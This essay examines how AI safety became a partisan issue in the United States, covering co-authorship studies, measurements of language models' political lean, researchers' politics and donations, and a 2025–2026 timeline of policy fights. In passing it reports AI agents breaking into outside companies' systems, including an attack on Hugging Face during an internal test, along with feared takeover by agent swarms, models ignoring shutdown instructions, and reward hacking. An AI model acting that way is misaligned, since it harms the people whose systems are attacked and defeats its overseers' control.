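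### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the safety and ethics camps are. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, four on machine learning in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They listed 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" (when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted), and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "facial recognition". They found at least one of these phrases in 11,831 of the papers.

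A phrase search of this kind catches a lot of irrelevant papers. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. So Roytburg and Miller had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

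Each paper's score is its number of safety phrases divided by its total number of safety and ethics phrases. A paper with three safety phrases and one ethics phrase scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. There were 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Authors got scores in the same way from all their papers, and the network consists of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

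The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same camp, a measure of homophily (the tendency to associate with people like oneself). If these people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the share would have been about 51%. The same-camp share was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher.

The 83.1% deserves less weight, though. By the published definitions, a pure safety author has written only papers without ethics phrases, and a pure ethics author only papers without safety phrases. Two such people can't have shared a paper, because it would contain neither kind of phrase and so wouldn't be in the collection. Yet the figures imply many links between the camps. (The percentages are consistent with 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, since 277/377 is 73.5%,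 214/314 is 68.2% and 491/591 is 83.1%.) Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, to one side, and they don't explain how.

Co-authors will also tend to get the same label because their shared papers count toward both of their scores. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper is half of each person's record. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with copies in which they had shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling removes this effect, so some of the difference between the network and the copies comes from the method.

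Their network of papers is a better guide, because each paper's label depends only on its own words. It shows two distinct literatures, with many people contributing to both. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and 71.2% of links joined papers from the same camp, compared with about 52% if authors had ignored the division. But only 46.5% of the links from safety papers went to other safety papers, and the rest went to ethics papers.

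Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 58.0% of those chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and they would link the camps wherever someone drew the line between them.

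Another test measured the share of pairs who were connected within a limited number of steps, counting two people who have written together as one step apart.

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of the mixed pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, which supports their claim of a divide. But at five or more steps, ethics researchers were more likely to be able to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. The ethics field is scattered, perhaps because it draws on law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science.

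The study contains no information about anyone's political views, so none of this is evidence about party politics. People write papers with colleagues in their department, with their students and with people they meet at specialist conferences. Chemists mostly write with chemists, but that doesn't show that chemists and physicists vote differently. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without collaborating. To show that the camps were politically opposed, researchers would need to match the network with surveys or voting records. If the camps did become opposed, their separation would make things worse, since there would be fewer friendships between them.

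### How disputed values enter technical work

The study also shows how much "safety" can cover. One example of a safety paper in its instructions to the language model was a new method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content. Safety in this sense is much broader than preventing catastrophe, and includes work on both systems that evade their operators and chatbots that tell offensive jokes.

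People broadly agree that an AI evading its operators is bad, but they disagree about which jokes are harmful. The human raters whose preferences shape a model settle much of this disagreement, following guidelines that the company writes. If a user asks for a speech against same-sex marriage, a rater whose guidelines discourage exclusionary language may prefer a refusal, while a religious conservative may find the refusal insulting. If a user asks for a speech in favour of abortion rights, a rater who believes abortion is killing might consider the speech harmful, while another might consider a refusal harmful. The training process turns whichever preference wins into a number, and the engineers who use that number may never see the dispute.

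"Bias" raises the same difficulty. Suppose a program scores 100 job applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and 40 people in one group and 20 in the other score above 70. If the employer uses 70 as the pass mark for everyone, it accepts 40% of one group and 20% of the other, so to get equal acceptance rates it must use different pass marks. American law has a term for each complaint. Disparate impact is when a neutral rule produces unequal results, and disparate treatment is when an employer treats people differently because of their group. Both terms are on Roytburg and Miller's list for finding ethics papers. An engineer asked to remove bias from the program has to choose between two ideas of fairness that American politicians have fought over for decades.

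This complicates one of Roytburg and Miller's proposals for uniting the field, a shared test in which a model must both resist jailbreaking (attempts to trick it into ignoring its rules) and treat groups fairly. Such a test might bring the camps together, but its safety score would depend on a definition of group fairness. A politician who objected to that definition would have a reason to reject the whole score, including the part about security. Reporting the two results separately would avoid this.

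### Measuring the political slant of language models

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, examined seven language models current in mid-2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They first asked each model to rank the five principles of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people's moral judgements rest on. Liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do. All seven models ranked care first and fairness second. The paper's title comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a founder of the theory, who replied when the team emailed him the results.

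The team then gave the models twelve established political questionnaires. Each model gave its own answers and estimated those of a typical politically active American adult. The team divided the difference between the two by the length of the scale, so that a 10-point gap on a 65-point scale counts as about 15%, and averaged the results. GPT-4o and Perplexity's model leaned furthest left, Claude and DeepSeek moderately left, and Meta's and Mistral's models slightly left. Google's Gemini had no measurable lean on this average, so the title is a slight exaggeration. On a ten-question index that the Pew Research Center has used since 1994, GPT-4o chose the liberal answer every time, while Meta's model scored exactly in the middle.

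Neuman and colleagues measured against the models' own estimates of American opinion, which may be inaccurate. They say the results would be nearly the same if measured from the middle of each scale. On the Pew index, which runs from −10 to +10, the models' estimates of the public average were between 0 and 1, and the real average is about zero.

A more serious objection is that a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. People usually ask a chatbot to do things like summarise a news story or explain a tax proposal, and its slant there could be larger, smaller or absent. Few ask it to choose between two statements about government waste. The wording of a question can also change the answer. Neuman and colleagues accept that models can't reliably explain their own reasoning, so GPT-4o's statement that it reflects "democratic norms" is weak evidence about why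 it leans left.

Other methods give similar results, however. Neuman and colleagues found a dozen papers on the subject from 2022 to 2025, all reporting a left lean. One team compared ChatGPT's answers with the positions of German and Dutch parties. Another had it impersonate political figures in the United States, Brazil and Britain. An accounting professor asked it for limericks about politicians and found that it wrote kinder ones about liberals. Several of these papers tested ChatGPT, so their results are not fully independent, but it would be odd for such different methods to share the same error.

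Neuman and colleagues suggest four causes:

- The training text comes disproportionately from urban, educated, Western writers.
- Human raters reward answers that avoid harm and exclusion.
- Academic ethics stresses universal principles close to care and fairness.
- Companies steer models towards the values least likely to cause a backlash.

They compared models before and after the later stages of training and found that those stages generally increased the lean. This fits the view that raters and guidelines contribute to the lean, and it means the raw text doesn't fully explain it. It doesn't show whether anyone intended the result. Neuman and colleagues attribute the lean to training on democratic, rights-focused writing and deny that it reflects programmers' personal preferences, but the questionnaires can't rule those preferences out.

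They also object to calling the lean a bias. They argue that holding a political position is different from treating people unfairly, and that a model that favours stronger environmental rules does no injustice to people who disagree. That is reasonable for a single citizen, but a product that answers millions of people could influence many of them in one direction through a small, consistent tilt, and its owners are unelected. This worry lies behind the federal order against "woke AI". None of these studies links the lean to a greater risk of losing control of a model.

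### The researchers' own politics

One possible explanation for the models' lean is the politics of the people who work on them. In the spring of 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). About 55% called themselves at least somewhat progressive, and four people called themselves conservative. Men greatly outnumbered women, and most respondents were under 30. They valued compassion highly and tradition little, a pattern similar to the language models', while their views on liberty were spread evenly around the middle.

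Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of the 125 by posting a form on LessWrong and offering a $40 donation for each eligible respondent. Researchers who don't read the forum therefore had little chance to take part, and there is no response rate. Even a random sample of that size would have left the true share of conservatives uncertain, at anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The survey also predates Trump's second term and the recent fights over AI. It is good evidence that conservatives were scarce in one important part of the field in 2024, but a poor guide to exact proportions or to the field today.

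Effective altruists have a similar profile. Of about 2,000 respondents to a 2024 survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right. These respondents were also self-selected. Neither set of figures covers AI ethics researchers, so they are not evidence that the two camps differ in their politics. Both may lean left, in which case the stereotype of a right-wing safety camp would be wrong.

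The resemblance between researchers and models may have a simple cause, such as similar schooling. The raters who judge models' answers are usually not alignment researchers, and companies write the guidelines. Showing that researchers pass on their politics to models would require comparing models built by teams with different views but similar data and instructions.

### Donations by laboratory staff

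Records of political donations avoid some of the problems of surveys, because federal law requires campaigns to report donors once they have given $200 in total. In Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, journalists counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees up to March 2026, and 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees. (Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, a funder whose own staff gave to some of the same candidates.)

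All seven candidates in Transformer's separate list of AI-related gifts by Anthropic employees are Democrats. They received about $780,000 in total. The largest sums went to Alex Bores ($263,000) and Scott Wiener ($202,199), who wrote AI safety laws in New York and California respectively. Both were running for Congress in places where Democrats almost always win, so the donors were in effect choosing between Democrats. The list also includes only recipients connected with AI. It would leave out an employee's gift to an anti-abortion group or an environmental charity, so it doesn't show how staff divide between the parties.

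Google employees gave $274,451 to AI-related recipients, according to Transformer, and $18,500 (7%) of that went to the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found in 2022 that 15% of political donations by staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans, a larger share than in the two previous election cycles. The 2022 figure covers all political giving, so the difference between 15% and 7% doesn't necessarily mean that staff moved left.

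In these records, donations follow positions on AI more than party. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 each to a Democratic and a Republican group that back AI regulation. At OpenAI the division is between staff and management. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that 16 employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one that opposes Bores and one that supports Trump. The donors are a small, self-selected group, and some work in recruiting or sales, not research.

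Donations and open letters are advocacy, and a researcher can take part in either without letting it affect her results. Her politics are least likely to matter where other people can repeat the work. If she reports that a model ignored a shutdown instruction in 12 trials out of 100, a critic from either party can run the trials again. Her politics are more likely to matter when she decides which danger to study or what counts as harm, because repeating an experiment won't show whether she asked the right question. Berg and colleagues worried that a lack of conservatives could cause problems like those found elsewhere in academia, especially as safety researchers do more policy advocacy. One way to find out would be to have progressive and conservative researchers independently assess the dangers of the same models, but it would be hard to recruit enough conservatives, who made up four of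 125 respondents.

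## The public record: how AI safety became a party matter in the United States

This section uses what officials signed, renamed, bought and posted to trace how party leaders came to disagree about AI in public, because the politics of researchers and donors can't show that. In 2023 leading Republicans and Democrats were asking for much the same things. On 14 September 2026 the president called AI risk a hoax, and the leader of the House Democrats answered that it was "very real".

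### 2023: senators from both parties ask for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he asked for controls on how companies develop models and for a system of testing and audits. In September the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a joint plan under which an independent body would license the developers of the most advanced AI.

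The Biden administration mostly relied on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to a set of safeguards. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the promises involved outside checks on AI systems, but that nobody had said who would do them or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September.

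The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also listed the administration's work against algorithmic bias in home valuations and an order telling federal agencies to root out bias in new technologies. Both the safety camp and the ethics camp could find something they wanted in it. But a conservative who disliked Biden's policies on discrimination now saw AI safety presented alongside those policies.

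### 2024 and 2025: "safety" becomes a suspect word

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left the company and complained that it had put products ahead of safety. His departure restarted an old argument in Silicon Valley. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "safety" with "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. "Safety" now covered extinction, bias and guardrails, the restrictions that keep chatbots from producing lies and abuse.

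The guardrails caused the trouble with the right. A company that didn't want its image generator to draw only white professionals could overcorrect, so that the generator drew an all-black group of American founders. Google embarrassed itself in roughly this way in February 2024. Many conservatives took such images as proof that AI companies were "woke", and Elon Musk began to argue that a safe AI tells the truth even when it is politically incorrect.

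That July the Republican Party took up the complaint, promising in its platform to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The order did contain sections on discrimination, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, a rule aimed at dangers such as biological weapons. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and issued no fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to an Associated Press report reprinted by Business Standard as *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

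Three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. He advised governments to be wary when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules may mostly protect the company. The speech gave the tech right what it wanted. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

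In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body from the Biden years. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, but he kept testing advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as the centre's main job.

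The next month Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell any model to other customers. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and cites the altered founders as an example of its effect on AI. Conservative activists had campaigned for something like the order. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the companies to resist, and other critics objected that officials would decide what counts as neutral. The complaint behind the order had some basis, since most of the models Neuman and colleagues tested that year leaned left.

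The order is the clearest case in the record of AI entering the culture war in the narrow sense, and it has almost nothing to do with AI risk. On the same day, the administration published an AI plan that proposed more research into how AI systems reach their outputs and how to keep them under control. The plan shows that the government hadn't entirely turned against safety research, although the order alone would give that impression.

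The quarrel reached the safety camp in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had worked with the administration on many things and that AI policy shouldn't be partisan. Sacks has also spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he says includes former Biden officials, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. With that framing, a Republican could dismiss a warning about AI by pointing to the party of the people behind it.

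### The Pentagon breaks with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, using a 2018 power meant to keep parts from the Chinese firm Huawei out of American military hardware. It had also threatened to use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. If the declaration stands, contractors such as Amazon and Google must keep Anthropic's AI out of their Pentagon work.

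In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks the government had a strong case for buying from someone other than Anthropic, because no army can let a supplier switch off equipment it depends on. He compares this to a hypothetical Democratic administration that relied on Musk's Starlink satellites while Musk reserved the right to cut them off in any war Congress hadn't authorised. But Patel objects to the government's attempt to damage Anthropic's other business.

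Patel also shows why the limit on surveillance mattered in practice. America has about 100 million security cameras. Using an AI system to process one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, so in two years the same surveillance would cost about $300 million a year.

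The dispute doesn't divide people neatly into left and right. It angered the president's allies, who saw a company dictating terms to an elected government. It also won Anthropic admirers among people who fear state power, some of whom, like Patel, oppose AI regulation. He calls the safety camp naive for wanting a regulator, because phrases like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague enough for an official to use against a model that criticises tariffs or refuses an improper order. A safety advocate can answer that the Pentagon applied its pressure through statutes that have nothing to do with AI, so doing without a regulator protects nobody. Still, the episode gave people who fear concentrated power a reason to fear a Republican administration, though Richard Ngo had described that fear as a mainly Republican concern.

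In June the government acted against Anthropic again, blocking foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers for a time and called the affair a misunderstanding, according to *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. By the summer, an administration that opposed AI regulation had used federal power against one AI company twice, and neither case concerned the danger of losing control of an AI system.

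### September 2026: a resignation, an essay and the "hoax" posts

That danger dominated the news in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

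According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, Coxon said that many staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but felt they must stay in the race in case someone less careful won it. He told an interviewer that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Bernie Sanders backed Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development.

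On Saturday the 12th Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of the next AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

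His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where legal barriers exist. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as it could be verified. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

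Trump's first reaction was mixed. In Ireland that weekend he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026), but the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Trump diz que proteção para IA é presidente 'forte e inteligente'* (2026), also reports him accepting that AI needs some regulation. On Monday the 14th he dropped that concession. In a run of posts he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a strong and smart president. The post about the "Radical Left" and the "Global Warming Scam" tied AI safety to the Democrats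 and to climate change, on which the parties had split long ago.

That day the president also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience of investors and founders that robots would not take over.

Other Republicans followed within hours or days. Vance said that Americans shouldn't be scared of anything, and that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies should be responsible for safety and that Congress might resort to "red tape". Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election, and by the end of the week Sacks was speaking of an "orchestrated media campaign", according to the Los Angeles Times.

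Democrats took the opposite side just as quickly. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said "We need to act now". Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road with its headlights off and the president asleep. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said "we're doomed" if the only guardrail is a strong and smart president. The Democrats were seven weeks from an election, and their opponent was on the unpopular side of the question. Clark was trying to stay out of the party fight. He went on Fox News, thanked Trump for his attention and asked for a common-sense safety framework.

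With the leaders of the two parties on opposite sides, AI safety was now politicised, six days after Coxon's first post.

### The administration's reasons

Apart from the insults, Trump and his allies had several arguments, and they deserve an answer on their merits.

Their most common argument was that if America slowed down and China didn't, China would catch up, and that whoever led in AI would have the stronger economy and army. Johnson said that a rushed emergency session of Congress would lose America the race and threaten every American. The Los Angeles Times columnist who attacked Trump's posts conceded this point, arguing that a superintelligence built to favour authoritarian rule would be a disaster for free countries.

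Amodei shares the worry. His plan starts with companies in democracies, and he wants to keep American controls on exports to China. He argues that coordinated pacing could gain a year or two without giving up the American lead. Altman answered more bluntly that no amount of competitive pressure justifies recklessness. Trump's case depends on the size of the lead, and his own posts weaken it. He wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", and a country that far ahead can delay briefly without losing its lead. If the lead is thin, a one-sided slowdown could give it up, and Trump's argument is much stronger. But it then becomes an argument for a deal with China, which some of his critics were asking for. Sanders hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a pause at their meeting later that month. They didn't, but the two governments agreed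 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Trump's second argument was that Washington already has enough "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and he cited the actions against Anthropic as proof. Those actions show that a president can hurt an AI company, but not that he can prevent a loss of control over AI. The June block restricted who could use a finished product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were running an unreleased model in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so a rule about foreign customers would not have applied to them.

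Money was at stake too. AI construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, and stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Trump wrote. Lost growth is a real cost of slowing down, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

The case for suspecting company motives is stronger than Trump's version of it. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, while Vance implied that the rules would help them. They can't both be right about the same rules, and Vance's theory is more plausible because large companies can absorb costs that would bankrupt small ones. A writer in The American Conservative goes further, charging that pacing would create a cartel. The writer points out that METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no money from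 AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

Critics well to the left of Vance had the same suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published on Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf granted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but asked why the leader of that race should set its speed. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, also opposed the exemption, and told the companies at a Senate hearing, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't."

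Coxon's case is the strongest evidence against the claim that the warnings are marketing. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The executives could still have had a financial motive, since they do own shares and were preparing to sell some to the public. But their motives matter mainly for deciding who should write the rules. Whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet is a technical question, and Amodei could be right about it even if he is self-interested.

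The last reason was effective altruism. In the week of 21 September, a memo by a Trump political adviser who didn't work for the White House circulated there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", foreigners to citizens and possible machine minds to Americans. The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of the movement and called his family and business ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned abortion and veganism, without connecting either to him.

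Anthropic's leaders responded by denying that they were effective altruists. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother has told interviewers he isn't a member of the movement. These denials are not entirely convincing, because much early AI safety funding came from effective altruists. A stronger answer is that the movement's views on shrimp welfare have no bearing on whether AI agents can break into other companies' computers. Hinton, Musk and Altman have also warned about AI, and people can check their arguments without taking a position on animal welfare.

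Dislike of the movement isn't confined to the right. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor, with money in an AI company, who calls the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. Still, the memo is the closest thing in the record to a direct attempt to make AI risk a culture war issue. Almost none of it is about AI policy. It encourages readers to judge warnings by the diet, religion and loyalties of the people who give them. We can't tell from the memo how many people in the White House believed it, and events the following week suggest that the president wasn't bound by it.

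### The accord of 29 September

Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials had advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by 28 September he had been to a private dinner at the White House. The next day he joined Trump and a crowd of technology executives to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

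The accord is one page long. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

- internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't hack into other systems
- a team inside the company to make sure those checks work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

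Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally enforceable. The signers agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

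Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord covers roughly the first step in Amodei's essay, without the employee-like access. On the second step, the companies agreed to meet and develop standards but accepted no limit on speed. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself.

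Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an accord on outside checks of AI systems, including their tendency to hack, which is evidence against the view that the posts closed the subject for Republicans. The accord looks much like Biden's 2023 commitments, which five of the six companies had also signed (xAI, which was new that year, had not). O'Brien and Miller noticed in 2023 that nobody had the job of holding the companies to their word, and that is still true. A voluntary promise may have been proportionate then, but it is harder to defend after a summer in which two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems.

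Trump signed another order the same day, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Safety campaigners use nearly the same word for what they want to ban, so a bill to outlaw superintelligence, such as the one Sanders had promised, would now use the government's official name for all AI.

### The split on the right

Much of the record doesn't fit the split described so far, with Republicans against regulation and Democrats for it. Resistance to AI within Trump's movement predates the posts. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (June 2025) described Steve Bannon telling his podcast audience that irresponsible people were building AI for money, power and their own eternal life, and that "it must be stopped". That October, he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that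 it is safe and the public supports it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, and Susan Rice, who served under three Democratic presidents, also signed.

The day after the "hoax" posts, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Sanders warned that AI could escape human control, announced a bill with the Texas Democrat Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, and called the president's ignorance embarrassing. Bannon spoke next. "We're not doomers," he said, but he wouldn't give the companies "carte blanche". He rejected the idea that anyone who wants to slow down is helping China.

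The two agreed on little else. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to end the exchange of chips and knowledge and send Chinese researchers home from American labs, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A bill that satisfied one would probably put off the other. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from the party's left, backed a pause the following day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). The assembly therefore moved at least one more politician on the left to support a pause, but no prominent one on the right.

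Republican candidates had their own reasons to keep their distance from Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government could catch up, a position close to Amodei's, and he wanted a one-year halt to new data centres in his state. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) also reports that Rogers's Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, regardless of what he had said himself. An issue can become partisan this way even when candidates agree about it, because each side campaigns against the other's leader.

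Conservative writers were divided as well. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market columnist who has fought Sanders on health care and climate policy agreed with nearly all of his fears about AI, including the power of a few technology companies, but hesitated over the remedy because he distrusts large regulations. RedState compared the alarm about AI to Chinese propaganda during the pandemic, then asked its readers whether the critics might have a point. Some Democrats disagreed with one another too. Jeffries wanted action, but some of the party's strategists advised a softer line for fear of the industry's campaign money, according to the Los Angeles Times.

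### Critics on the left who think AI is overrated

Some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents on the left fit the left-right story even less well, because they think the extinction warnings are part of the sales pitch. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is largely a marketing term for programs that imitate text without understanding it, and that people who predict doom or abundance both help the companies by exaggerating what their products can do. They want strong protection for workers, artists and people judged by automated systems, and they regard talk of rogue machines as a distraction from these concerns.

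This kind of doubt isn't exclusively left-wing. Yann LeCun, then a senior scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that before worrying about controlling superhuman AI, people needed the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat. The doubt has also become harder to defend. By September 2026 AI agents had worked together to break into outside companies, and critics who think AI can't do much have to explain how. Bender and Hanna's complaints about wages and surveillance don't depend on AI being weak, so the group could concede that AI is capable and still keep most of its political positions.

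These critics are closer to Sacks than to Sanders on whether the danger is real, since Sacks calls the panic a psyop and they call it hype. But they oppose Sacks on what to do about the companies. It would be a mistake to count them as supporters of AI safety because they vote Democratic and want regulation, or to group them with Trump because they laugh at the idea of extinction. Their position may also explain why Democrats were slow to take up AI risk before 2026, although Karpf's essay shows that a left-wing critic can distrust Amodei completely and still take the danger seriously enough to object to his being in charge.

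### What the order of events can prove

Trump's posts can't have started the quarrel, because the Republican platform had tied AI rules to left-wing ideology more than two years earlier. Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation didn't start as a response to Amodei's essay either, since he had voiced it in Paris nineteen months earlier.

The cause of any one step is much harder to establish. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, the posts, a fall in the markets and the Bannon-Sanders assembly all happened within eight days, in the last weeks of an election campaign. If Republicans' opinions shifted in October, any of these could have been the cause, and only comparing similar people who did and didn't see a message can separate their effects.

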